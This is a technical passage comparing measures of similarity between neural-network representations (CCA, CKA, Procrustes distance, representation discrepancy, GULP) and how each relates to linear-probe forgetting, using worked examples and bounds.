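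Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces this cut with weights. Let hₖ be the list of values that the k-th weighted sum of X's neurons takes over the inputs (a canonical variable), and let xⱼ be the activations of neuron j of X. The weight on ρₖ is

αₖ = Σⱼ |hₖ · xⱼ|,

and the score is Σₖ αₖρₖ / Σₖ αₖ. Correlations count for more if their canonical variables account for much of the activity in X. Kornblith and colleagues showed that if we square the dot products in the weights, and square the correlations too, the result is exactly the linear-fit R² (when X is no wider than Y). The measure is thus a close relative of linear regression. Its absolute values do have one odd effect, though. Rotating X changes the sum of absolute values, but not the sum of squares, so projection-weighted CCA depends on which axes the neurons of X happen to use.

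### Rotations only

Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes the idea behind D, aligning first and measuring what is left, and allows only rotations and reflections. It also adds up squared errors instead of taking the worst one:

d(X,Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖_F,

where Q is an orthogonal matrix. If one layer is narrower, we can add neurons to it that always output zero.

This minimum has a closed form. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F², minus twice the sum of the products of matching entries in X and YQ. Rotating Y doesn't change its norm, so Q only affects the last term. The largest value that this term's sum can reach is the sum of the singular values sₖ of YᵀX, which gives

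d² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2·Σₖ sₖ.

CKA uses the same singular values, but its numerator is the sum of their squares, so large shared directions dominate it more.

For "stretched", the singular values are 40 and 4, so d² = 8 + 404 − 88 = 324 and the distance is 18. For "lost", the only singular value is 4, so d² = 8 + 4 − 8 = 4 and the distance is 2. The rescaling produces nine times the distance that losing a feature does, even though a linear readout can undo the rescaling but can't recover the lost feature.

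Much of this comes from the difference in overall magnitude. Williams and colleagues therefore also define an angular version, which gives both representations a norm of 1 after centering and measures the angle between them at the best rotation:

cos θ = Σₖ sₖ / (‖X‖_F·‖Y‖_F).

The angles are about 39° for "stretched" and 45° for "lost". *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared distance after the same normalisation. This squared distance equals 2 − 2·cos θ and ranges from 0 to 2.

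Both versions obey the triangle inequality. D fails it because T can multiply the error from Z to Y by as much as ‖T‖. If T is a rotation, this factor is 1, so d(X,Z) ≤ d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).

Williams and colleagues call this family generalized shape metrics, after the branch of statistics that compares shapes regardless of rotation. They connect rotation-based comparison to CCA through whitening, which rescales a representation so that it varies equally in all directions. Before aligning the representations, they replace each centered one with a weighted average of its whitened version, with weight 1 − α, and the original, with weight α. At α = 1, the result is the angular distance above. At α = 0, cos θ equals the average canonical correlation. Values in between correspond to regularised CCA.

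Using angles as distances fixes CCA's violation of the triangle inequality. For example, three layers with one neuron each might output s1, s1 + s2 and s2. The correlation between neighbouring layers is 1/√2, and the correlation between the first and last is 0. With 1 − ρ as the distance, the two steps add up to 0.59, but the direct distance is 1. The angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, so the inequality holds.

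Flattening each image's convolutional activations into one long vector causes another problem. A rotation can then scramble the positions in the image, so the comparison treats a coherent image and a scrambled one as equivalent. Williams and colleagues define a variant that distinguishes the two but still ignores shifts of the whole image. The best shifts they found between pairs of trained networks were typically close to zero.

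### The same cases under every measure

The next table lists which changes leave each score the same. "Y only" means that the score stays the same if we apply the change to Y, but can differ if we apply it to X.

| Measure | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Multiplying everything by one constant | Same in both directions | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-fit R² | Y only | yes | yes | no | no |
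| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no (its angle: yes) |
| SVCCA | only if the kept directions stay the same | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Y only | Y only | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Angular shape distance | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D | Y only | yes | Y only | no | no |

Projection-weighted CCA lacks the first two invariances for X, which supplies the weights, but has them for Y, which enters the formula only through the directions it spans. Kornblith and colleagues list it as lacking both invariances entirely. All the measures except D usually include centering in their definition, so they also ignore shifts.

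The four cases below use only s1 and s2. In the last case, "small feature lost", X = (10·s1, s2) and Y = s1, so the later representation, Y, has lost s2, which accounted for about 1% of the variance in X.

| Case | R², X from Y | R², Y from X | CCA | SVCCA (99%) | Linear CKA | Shape angle | D(X,Y) | D divided by size of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.714 | 39° | 0 | 0 |
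| Lost | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 45° | 1 | 0.71 |
| Opposed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 79° | 0 | 0 |
| Small feature lost | 0.990 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 | 6° | 1 | 0.10 |

CKA barely separates the first two rows. For "stretched" it is (4·400 + 4·4)/(√32·√160,016) ≈ 0.714, and for "lost" it is 16/(√32·4) ≈ 0.707. If the stretching factor grows beyond 10, the first score falls towards the second, because Y's table of dot products increasingly resembles that of s1 alone. A CKA of 0.71 therefore doesn't show whether the network has amplified one feature or dropped another. D distinguishes the two cases, and so does R² if we predict X from Y.

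CCA misses the loss for a different reason. The total overlap in "lost" is 1, and the smaller representation has one neuron, so dividing the overlap by the smaller dimension gives a score of 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) also divides by the smaller dimension. With this convention, CCA measures whether the larger representation contains the smaller one, which it does here. Dividing by the larger dimension would give 0.5, but then a layer could never score 1 against a wider one, even if the extra neurons were only copies with a little noise added.

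In the table, CKA is lowest for "Opposed", although a linear readout can extract exactly the same features from both representations, and highest for "Small feature lost", although one of the two features is gone. Whether this is a fault depends on whether one thinks a feature's size is meaningful.

### Should the size of a feature count?

A network can compute the same function whether a neuron outputs s2 or 10·s2, because the next layer can adjust its weights to compensate. By this argument, which Raghu and colleagues relied on, the neuron's scale should not affect the measured similarity.

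Kornblith and colleagues object that scale affects training, and "stretched" shows how. Suppose we train a linear readout on Y = (10·s1, s2) by gradient descent on the squared error. Each weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the sum of squares along its direction, which is 400 for s1 and 4 for s2. The readout therefore learns to use s1 about a hundred times faster than s2. If training stops early, it may hardly use s2, even though a perfect readout exists. When a network has more weights than it needs, the scale of its inputs also affects which of the many solutions training reaches. Kornblith and colleagues also cite the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, as evidence that scale matters to learning.

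In the linear case, by contrast, rotating the inputs doesn't change the course of gradient descent. For deeper networks whose random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. So the argument from training supports a measure that ignores rotations but not stretches.

If a score is unchanged by rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual neurons, it is also unchanged by every other invertible linear map. This is because the singular value decomposition writes every invertible matrix as a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

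Empirically, networks trained from different random starts share mainly their large components. In two networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the shared space in the pooling layer near the output had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. They also studied networks that translate English into German, which alternate between two kinds of sublayer. After an operation that rescales each channel, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, with each kind of sublayer resembling its own kind. This pattern appeared consistently across networks, but CCA could not show it because its scores were the same before and after the rescaling.

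A measure that ignores everything a later layer could undo, including nonlinear maps, can become uninformative. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, ignores every invertible map, linear or not. Some networks are invertible from end to end, and in those the mutual information between any two layers equals the information content of the input. The score is therefore the same for every pair of layers and doesn't reflect what the layers do.

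This last argument is weaker than it looks, because linear maps are a natural place to stop if the question is what a linear readout can extract. The argument from training is stronger, but it is about which weights a network is likely to find, whereas the compensation argument is about what a network could compute from a representation with the right weights. The finding that networks agree on their large components shows that scale is reproducible, but it doesn't show that small components are dispensable.

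Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, take a view closer to that of Raghu and colleagues. Their paper develops the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and it treats both a feature's scale and the number of neurons that carry copies of it as irrelevant to the task. They predict that among networks that perform well on hard tasks, linear fits should track behaviour better than CKA does. They acknowledge that a 2024 comparison by Bo and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute this to the comparison's mix of trained and randomised networks, which favours CKA because it picks up the large changes that training makes. This explanation is plausible, but they leave testing their prediction to future work.

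The compensation argument is stronger for Kim and colleagues' purpose, at least for Y. They wanted to know whether the later network still contains the features the earlier one learned, and a feature that has shrunk to a tenth of its size is still there. But training a new readout to use that feature may take much longer, and D does not measure this.

### When one high score guarantees another

If CKA is exactly 1, the two tables of dot products are proportional, so one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other (after centering, and with silent neurons added if the widths differ). The shape angle is then 0. Each representation is also a linear image of the other, so R² is 1 in both directions and D is 0. However, D can also be 0 when CKA is below 1, as "stretched" shows.

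Real scores are never perfect, so the useful question is whether the order survives when they are merely high. Yamins and Nayebi proved that it does in one direction. If CKA is close to 1, there is a rotation with one overall rescaling that brings the centered representations close together. This is one of the maps that a linear regression could choose, so the regression must do at least as well. A slightly weakened form of their bound is

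1 − R² ≤ √(2k·(1 − CKA)),

where k is the rank of the difference between the two tables of dot products after one of them has been rescaled. It is at most p + q. In "small feature lost", k = 2 and 1 − CKA is about 0.00005, so the bound gives 0.014. The true value of 1 − R² is 0.0099.

For wide layers, this bound guarantees a good linear fit only when CKA is very close to 1. With two layers of 100 neurons, k can be as large as 200, and guaranteeing an R² of 0.9 from this formula alone would require a CKA of at least 0.999975. A more favourable version of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1 − CKA instead of its square root, but it requires that the rank stays fixed and that the smallest nonzero components don't become arbitrarily small. Actual pairs of layers may fit each other much better than the worst case, but a CKA of 0.95 doesn't by itself establish a good linear fit.

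A good linear fit also doesn't mean that every feature has survived. CKA weights each component by its variance, and R² does the same for the components of X, so both can be close to 1 when a low-variance feature is missing. Ding and colleagues found that removing all but the largest principal components in the language encoder BERT barely changed CKA. D has the same weakness, and is only 10% of the size of X in the last row of the table.

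In the other direction there is no guarantee at all. Yamins and Nayebi construct pairs of layers that compute the same function and predict each other perfectly, while their CKA is as low as one likes. In terms of the two binary features, the first layer has M neurons that output s1 and one that outputs s2. The second has one neuron for s1 and M for s2. Each network divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so the copies make no difference to what it computes. A linear map can turn either layer into the other, which means that R² is 1 and D is 0. But M copies of a neuron multiply the sum of squares along its direction by M, and so

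CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

With ten copies this is 0.198, and with a hundred it is 0.020. The value for a hundred copies is the same as for "opposed" because multiplying one neuron's output by 10 changes the dot products in the same way as making a hundred copies of it.

These pairs are extreme, and in practice the scores are often correlated. Yamins and Nayebi cite a correlation of 0.67 between linear fits and CKA across a collection of models. They also show that correcting CKA first restores much of the missing implication from a linear match to high CKA. The correction merges duplicate neurons, removes redundant ones, and puts the rest on the same scale. If two networks then match linearly at two neighbouring layers, and the task makes real use of each neuron's nonlinearity, the corrected CKA of the earlier layer is 1. The correction requires knowing which neurons are duplicates or redundant,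 whereas R² and D need only the activations.

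## What does it say about linear probes?

Kim and colleagues proposed D as a substitute for a more familiar measurement, the fall in a linear probe's accuracy on an old task. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, defined that measurement and called it representation forgetting. One freezes the network after it has learned the old task, trains the best linear classifier on one layer's activations, and records its accuracy on test data. After the network has learned later tasks, one does the same again with the new activations and a fresh classifier, still using the old task's data. Then

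representation forgetting = accuracy of the best probe on X − accuracy of the best probe on Y.

(Read literally, their formula fits the second classifier to the later task's data, but their text makes clear that both use the old task's.)

This differs from the usual measure of forgetting because it trains a fresh classifier instead of keeping the network's old output layer. Suppose the old output layer reads s1 from the first neuron, and later training swaps the two neurons. The old layer now reads s2 and gets half the inputs wrong, while a fresh probe still gets all of them right. Davari and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in real networks. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks and trained a residual network on one after the other. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a fresh probe on the last block fell only from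 85.8% to 80.1%. In a sequence of ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a fresh probe at the end still reached 64.8%.

Representation forgetting can also be negative. Probes on the two earliest blocks of the CIFAR-10 network improved by about one percentage point after the second task. D cannot reflect an improvement because its lowest value is zero.

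### Copying a probe

Kim and colleagues connect D to probes with a short argument:

1. If D(X,Y) is small, there is a matrix T that brings T yᵢ close to xᵢ for every input of the old task.
2. Take any linear classifier C on X. Since T yᵢ is close to xᵢ, the scores CT yᵢ are close to the scores C xᵢ.
3. The product CT is also a matrix, so it is a linear classifier on Y.
4. A probe on Y can therefore match the accuracy of a probe on X, and a low discrepancy means little forgetting.

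Steps 1 and 3 are fine, but the paper doesn't quantify "close" in step 2 or the move from scores to accuracy in step 4. We can quantify both.

A linear probe C has one row of weights per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For input i, the original and copied scores differ by C(xᵢ − T yᵢ). This vector has length at most ‖C‖·D(X,Y), where ‖C‖ is the largest factor by which C lengthens any vector. So a probe with large weights can magnify the alignment error.

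Whether the prediction changes depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next one. If the vector of scores moves by a distance e, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2·e, which happens when one falls by e/√2 and the other rises by as much. The predicted class is therefore safe if

margin > √2·‖C‖·D(X,Y).

Multiplying C by ten multiplies both sides by ten, so rescaling the probe doesn't make its predictions any safer. A slightly sharper version uses distances to decision boundaries. Each pair of classes has a boundary where their scores are equal, and the copied probe makes the same prediction as the original for any input more than D from the nearest boundary of its predicted class. The accuracy lost by copying is therefore at most the share of inputs within D of a boundary.

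Kim and colleagues don't report the norms of their probes or the margins, so their values of D don't give a bound on lost accuracy.

There are also smaller gaps, because the fresh probe on Y isn't the copied probe and training usually minimises a loss instead of maximising accuracy. For the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classifiers, a change of e in the scores raises the loss by at most √2·e. The best unpenalised probe on Y therefore has an average training loss at most √2·‖C‖·E above that of C on X, where E is the root-mean-square error of the least-squares map. E is never larger than D, so this guarantee is at least as strong as one based on D. In the earlier example with one odd input among 1,000, D is 1 and 999 inputs lie exactly 1 from the boundary, so D can't guarantee that their predictions are preserved. E is 0.063, and the least-squares map preserves every prediction.

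If training penalises large weights, it may also fail to find the copied probe. Suppose X = (s1, s2) and Y = (s1, 0.01·s2). Then D is zero, but the copy of a probe for s2 needs a weight 100 times larger. The bound holds only for the inputs used to compute D. Davari and colleagues score their probes on test data, so a guarantee for their measure would need the same map to work on the test inputs too.

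### The same loss with three different values of D

In the "faint" case, X = (s1, 0.1·s2) and Y = s1. The later network has lost s2, which was already small. This is the "small feature lost" case from the last section with X scaled down by a factor of ten, so D falls from 1 to 0.1, while the other scores are as reassuring as before.

A probe for s2, however, falls from 100% accuracy on X to 50% on Y, which is chance. On X, it can classify all four inputs by the sign of the second neuron. On Y, the two inputs with s1 = +1 have identical representations but different values of s2. The probe has to give both the same answer, so it gets only one of them right, and the same happens for s1 = −1.

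The margin condition explains the failure. Every input in X lies 0.1 from the boundary of the probe for s2. This distance equals D, so the condition just fails. The same inputs lie 1 from the boundary of a probe for s1, so that probe is safe. If the lost neuron had output 0.001·s2, D would have been 0.001, and the s2 probe's accuracy would still have fallen to 50%. Without some information about the margins, no positive value of D, however small, rules out forgetting.

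The next table puts "faint" beside two other cases from before. In all three, Y = s1.

| Case | D(X,Y) | D divided by size of X | Linear-fit R² | Linear CKA | SVCCA (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint: X = (s1, 0.1·s2) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Lost: X = (s1, s2) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Large feature lost: X = (s1, 10·s2) | 10 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

In every row, a probe for s1 stays at 100% and a probe for s2 falls from 100% to 50%. Only the size of the lost feature differs between rows, and D varies by a factor of 100.

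The last row also shows the opposite failure. If s1 gives the task's labels, the network has forgotten nothing that matters for the task, yet D is close to its maximum. D can even reach its maximum while a probe improves. Let X = s1 and Y = s2, with labels given by s2. Y can't predict X at all, so D is 1, the size of X, but the probe's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Kim and colleagues do not claim in their argument that a high D implies high forgetting. They do add that high forgetting implies a high D, but this is equivalent to saying that a low D implies low forgetting.

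Davari and colleagues give a real example of a representation changing a lot with little harm to a probe. In the next-to-last block of their CIFAR-10 network, CKA between the two snapshots was only 0.31 (a value they took from an earlier study with the same models and training procedure), and the probe lost 1.08 points. In the last block, CKA was only slightly lower, at 0.22, but the probe lost 5.72 points. A geometric score can therefore track a probe's performance only loosely. These results don't show that D was large in either block, because D can be zero when CKA is low.

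D behaves this way because it treats all readouts of X alike. The length of a vector is the largest value that any readout with a weight vector of length 1 can produce from it, so D is the worst error in copying any such readout on any input. Such a readout of the faint neuron produces only ±0.1, so losing the neuron causes an error of 0.1. To read s2 at full strength, a probe must use a weight of 10, which also multiplies the error by 10.

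### A correlation of 0.88

Kim and colleagues also offer evidence from trained networks that D tracks the probe drop. They plotted one against the other and fitted a straight line, which explained 88% of the variance on Split-CIFAR100 and 74% on ImageNet1K. They used a nine-block residual network trained on 50 tasks in a row, with two classes per task for CIFAR-100 and five for a downsampled ImageNet.

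The paper doesn't state what each plotted point represents. In similar plots elsewhere in the paper, each point is one of the nine blocks. If the same is true here, each correlation is calculated from nine points. If those points were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.74 correlation would run from about 0.2 to 0.94, but blocks of the same network aren't independent.

A correlation across layers also has a more basic problem. In these networks the probe drop increases with depth, so any quantity that grows with depth would correlate with forgetting. The size of X grows with depth too, and D is in the units of X and can't exceed its size. On ImageNet, the size of X (measured for this plot by the Frobenius norm) alone explained 84% of the variance in the probe drop across blocks, compared with 74% for D. The size of X is fixed before the network sees the second task, and computing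 it requires no alignment or later snapshot. So the plots don't show that D adds anything to a simple measurement of how large the activations are.

If the points are stages of training at a single layer, X is the same for all of them, so its size can't produce the correlation. But D and the probe drop both tend to grow as the network learns more tasks, so they would again share a trend. A more convincing test would divide D by the size of X, hold the layer and the number of later tasks fixed, and check whether tasks or random seeds with a higher ratio also have larger probe drops.

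One of their other comparisons avoids the problem of size. They computed D from the snapshot after the first task to the final network, and from the same snapshot to a network with random weights, so X is the same in both. At every layer, D was much smaller for the final network, which is decent evidence that it still held some of what it had learned for the first task. The comparison doesn't show how many points of probe accuracy that corresponds to.

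Despite the examples above, D and the probe drop could plausibly be correlated in practice. The results of Kornblith and colleagues suggest that training makes the features that separate the classes large. If so, a network that loses those features will have both a high D and a large probe drop. D would then be a reasonable guide for the task the network was trained on, but a less reliable one for a task that depends on a smaller feature.

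### Comparing predictions instead of activations

Another approach is to build the measure from the probes themselves. Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Transferred Discrepancy*, train one probe on each representation for the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. For linear regression the result has a simple form. Let z be the list of labels, centered, and let P_X z and P_Y z be the best linear predictions of z from X and from Y. The transferred discrepancy is

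TD(X,Y; z) = ‖P_X z − P_Y z‖² / n.

In the "faint" case with labels s2, the probe on X predicts s2 exactly and the probe on Y predicts zero, so TD is 1. With labels s1, TD is 0. The size of the lost feature doesn't affect TD, because the weights of a probe without a penalty can be as large as necessary. For the same reason, TD doesn't change under any invertible linear map of either representation, though Feng and colleagues list only rotations and overall rescaling.

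TD measures disagreement between probes, not loss of accuracy. If X = s1, Y = s2 and the labels are s1 + s2, the probe on X predicts s1 and the probe on Y predicts s2. Both have a mean squared error of 1, so neither representation is better for the task, but TD is 2. If the label is instead the product s1·s2, both probes fail by predicting zero, so TD is 0.

For a set of tasks, Feng and colleagues take the largest TD in the set. They also consider tasks made by adding a random readout of X to a random readout of Y. They first whiten both representations, and each readout's weights are a random point in a ball of radius 1. If both layers have p neurons, the average over these tasks is

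average TD = 2p/(p + 2) · (1 − R²_CCA),

where R²_CCA is the mean squared canonical correlation. The derivation is short. For canonical correlation ρₖ, with weights aₖ on X's side and bₖ on Y's, the task contributes (1 − ρₖ²)(aₖ² + bₖ² + 2ρₖaₖbₖ) to TD. The product aₖbₖ averages to zero, and the average square of one coordinate of a random point in the ball is 1/(p + 2). Adding up the p directions gives the formula.

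So CCA is, in effect, an average over random tasks, and an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons share 99 directions exactly and have nothing in common in the last. Then R²_CCA is 0.99, and the average TD is about 0.02. The worst task gives a TD of 2, because Feng and colleagues also prove that, with many inputs, the maximum over these tasks approaches the largest value of 2(1 − ρₖ)(1 + ρₖ)². (This expression actually peaks at ρ = 1/3, where it is about 2.37. The labels in the worst task are the sum of two canonical variables, and the sum is larger when these are correlated.)

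The paper's experiments show that the choice of task strongly affects how often classifiers trained on two networks' features disagree. Two residual networks were trained from different random starts to sort CIFAR-10 images into five groups, each made up of some of the ten classes. New classifiers were then trained on each network's features. They disagreed on 1% of test images when the task had two groups, 4% when it had the original five, and 21% when it had all ten classes. CKA between the two networks was about 0.92 throughout, since it doesn't depend on the task.

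They conclude that the two networks learned different features. But the 21% disagreement is partly due to the difficulty of the task. A classifier on these features reaches about 80% accuracy on the ten classes, and two such classifiers would disagree on at least 32% of images if their errors were independent. The actual disagreement is well below that, so the networks also make many of the same mistakes.

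### GULP and the ridge penalty

A probe whose weights can be arbitrarily large can recover a feature a millionth the size of the others, but in practice a probe can't rely on such a feature. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares probes trained by ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the squared error. It first centers each representation and rescales it so that its rows have a mean squared length of 1. The GULP distance is then the largest root-mean-square difference between the two probes' predictions, over all regression tasks whose labels have a mean square of at most 1.

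To compute it, let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the covariance matrices of X and Y, let Σ_XY be the matrix of covariances between them, and write A_X = (Σ_X + λI)⁻¹ and A_Y = (Σ_Y + λI)⁻¹. Their formula is

GULP² = tr(A_XΣ_XA_XΣ_X) + tr(A_YΣ_YA_YΣ_Y) − 2·tr(A_XΣ_XYA_YΣ_XYᵀ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlaps mᵢⱼ from the last section make this easier to read. Ridge regression shrinks the prediction along a principal component with variance v by the factor v/(v + λ). If αᵢ and βⱼ are these factors for X and Y, then

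GULP² = Σᵢ αᵢ² + Σⱼ βⱼ² − 2·Σᵢⱼ αᵢβⱼmᵢⱼ.

With λ = 0 all the factors are 1, and for layers of equal width p this becomes 2p(1 − R²_CCA).

This formula can be larger than the maximum in the definition, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues state that the two are equal. A one-neuron example has X = s1, Y = s2 and λ = 0. If the labels have components a·s1 and b·s2, the probes predict exactly those components, and the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is √(a² + b²), which is at most 1. The formula gives √2. In general, the formula is an upper bound on the maximum, so the two probes' predictions are still guaranteed to differ by no more than the GULP value on every regression task of bounded size.

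For the three cases above, the formula gives these values:

| Case (Y = s1) | D(X,Y) | GULP, λ = 0 | GULP, λ = 0.01 | GULP, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint: X = (s1, 0.1·s2) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Lost: X = (s1, s2) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Large feature lost: X = (s1, 10·s2) | 10 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, GULP weights the three losses equally, as an ordinary probe does. With λ = 1, it gives the faint feature almost no weight. The user has to decide how small a feature can be before it is disregarded, and setting λ makes that decision explicit. D similarly gives more weight to large features, but it has no setting to change this.

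Part of the increase in the last row comes from s1, which the later network still represents. s1 was small next to s2 in X, so the penalised probe hardly used it, but it is the only feature in Y. GULP counts this change as a difference even though it helps any task that depends on s1, because GULP is symmetric and doesn't distinguish a gain from a loss. When λ is positive, the GULP distance is zero only if one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other (after the initial centering and rescaling), and it obeys the triangle inequality.

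Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the measure on 37 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge regression on each network's features, and ranked all pairs of networks by how much their predictions differed on 3,000 test images. For each λ in the regressions, GULP with the same λ matched this ranking better than CCA, projection-weighted CCA or CKA did. This is encouraging as a check on the estimate, but the algebra implies a good match for tasks like random labels, while tasks people care about may depend on a few particular directions.

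### What the older scores average over

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, put CCA, CKA and GULP into a single framework. They take a list of labels z and find the best readout of z from each representation, under some penalty on the weights. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs on each input and sum the products to get the decoding similarity for z. Finally, they average this similarity over random labels that are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance.

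The normalised average is the mean squared CCA if the penalty is on the size of the readout's output, and linear CKA if it is on the length of the weights. Mixing the two penalties gives ridge regression, and the summed squared difference between the outputs, averaged over random labels, is then exactly the GULP formula. The formula exceeds the maximum in the one-neuron example because it adds up the disagreement along every direction.

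The result also explains CKA's high score in the "faint" case. The CKA readout weights each neuron in proportion to its covariance with the labels and doesn't correct for neurons that vary little, so its output for labels s2 is only a hundredth as strong as for labels s1. Losing s2 therefore barely changes the average, although an ordinary probe would have amplified s2.

Harvey and colleagues also derive scores for the best and worst single task. The plain worst-case score has limited use because it is never above zero. If every input has the same label, centering the data leaves nothing to decode, so the similarity score for this task is zero even for two identical layers. For Procrustes distance, they prove that a small distance guarantees a small average difference between the readouts. The converse holds only when the variance of the representations is concentrated in a few directions.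 Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, drops the labels and compares the distributions of outputs that random linear readouts would produce.

The measures can now be set side by side:

| Measure | Tasks or readouts | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Representation forgetting | one chosen task | average |
| D | worst readout of X with weights of length 1 | worst |
| Transferred discrepancy | one chosen task, or the worst in a set | average |
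| CCA | average over random labels, no penalty on the weights | average |
| Linear CKA | average over random labels, penalty on the weights | average |
| GULP | bounds the worst task, and averages over random labels | average |

### When to train the probe instead

A fresh linear probe is better than representation discrepancy for testing whether a network can still do a particular old task, provided labelled data for that task are available. The probe needs no assumption about margins, its result is in points of accuracy, and it can detect an improvement. Training one linear classifier on each snapshot also takes much less compute than solving for a map between two layers with thousands of neurons each. The margins are worth reporting too, because accuracy can stay the same while many inputs move closer to the boundary.

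D is more useful when there are no labels, or when the later uses of a representation aren't known. In all three cases in the tables, a probe for s1 would stay at 100% and not show that s2 had been lost, while D is nonzero. A researcher who uses D this way should compare it with the distance from the features of interest to their decision boundaries, not with an absolute threshold.

Probe accuracy also has limits. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that performance on a task may not capture everything a network retains about the old data. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar caution from van de Ven and colleagues, who argue that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. In response, the paper adds other evidence, including a test of how much performance returns after resetting the network's classifier. A low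 D doesn't answer this objection, because it can show at most that a probe on the old features has a good copy on the new ones.

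## How many inputs does the comparison need?

A linear probe needs test data because a classifier with enough weights can memorise its training labels. The map T can overfit in the same way, and it has many more weights. D is defined as the error of T on the same inputs used to fit it. A small D may therefore mean that the later network has kept the old features, or only that its layer has enough neurons for T to fit any features on those inputs.

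### A map that works as a lookup table

Suppose the later snapshot of the four-point example has four neurons, and neuron i outputs 1 for input i and 0 for the other three. If the four columns of T are the four old activation vectors, then T yᵢ is column i, which is xᵢ, so D(X,Y) = 0. The columns of T can hold any numbers, so D would be zero for every other X too.

Zero would be correct if the network never saw any other inputs, because a linear readout could recover both features. But the inputs are normally a sample. A new picture of a red, round shape might activate none of the four neurons. T would then predict (0, 0), and the error would be √2, the full size of X.

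D(X,Y) is zero for every X whenever the rows of Y are linearly independent, meaning that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others'. YYᵀ is then invertible, and B = Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹X satisfies YB = X exactly. This holds even if X comes from an unrelated network or a random number generator. With n inputs, linear independence requires at least n neurons, and a layer that wide usually meets the condition.

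Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general version as their Theorem 1. Let Y and Y′ be two representations of the same n inputs, each with p neurons and rank n. Then any score s that is unchanged by invertible linear maps of its first argument satisfies s(Y,Z) = s(Y′,Z) for every Z.

The proof extends Y to an invertible square matrix M. Because Y has rank n, p ≥ n and its rows span n of the p dimensions, so we can add p − n rows below them that span the rest. Extending Y′ the same way gives M′. The matrix A = M⁻¹M′ is invertible and MA = M′. The first n rows of this equation give YA = Y′, so s(Y,Z) = s(YA,Z) = s(Y′,Z).

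Any formula that keeps this invariance therefore has the same problem, and gives a trained network and an untrained one the same score against any third network. (Centering lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, so the same argument applies with n − 1 in place of n.) Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, and they find it unnatural that a comparison should need more data than training did.

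### Chance agreement below the limit

Even when Y has far fewer neurons than there are inputs, least squares can partly fit activations that are unrelated to Y. Suppose the activations of one neuron of X on the n inputs form a vector that points in a random direction in n-dimensional space. Least squares reproduces the part of this vector that lies in the subspace spanned by the p neurons of Y. On average, a random vector has 1/n of its squared length along each of n perpendicular axes, so the fit recovers p/n of the squared length.

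With 512 neurons in Y and 1,000 inputs, the linear-fit R² is about 0.51 by chance. That is slightly higher than in the "lost" case, where R² is 0.5 because Y really contains one of the two features. The width of X doesn't matter, since the argument applies to each of its neurons separately.

Mean squared CCA has the same chance level, p/n, for two unrelated layers of p neurons compared on n inputs. Some canonical correlations can be exactly 1 whatever the networks have learned. For example, centering 1,000 inputs leaves 999 dimensions, so the 512-dimensional subspaces spanned by two layers of 512 neurons must share at least 25 dimensions, and at least 25 canonical correlations equal 1.

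Linear CKA isn't invariant to every invertible map, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it, and it stays well defined for layers of any width. It is still biased, though, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its chance level grows roughly in proportion to p/n. For unrelated Gaussian features of equal variance, a more exact value is p/(n + p).

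The table gives these chance levels for 1,000 inputs. The last column is E, the lower bound on D from the least-squares map, as a share of the root-mean-square length of X's rows.

| Neurons per layer | R² and mean squared CCA | Linear CKA | E as a share of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

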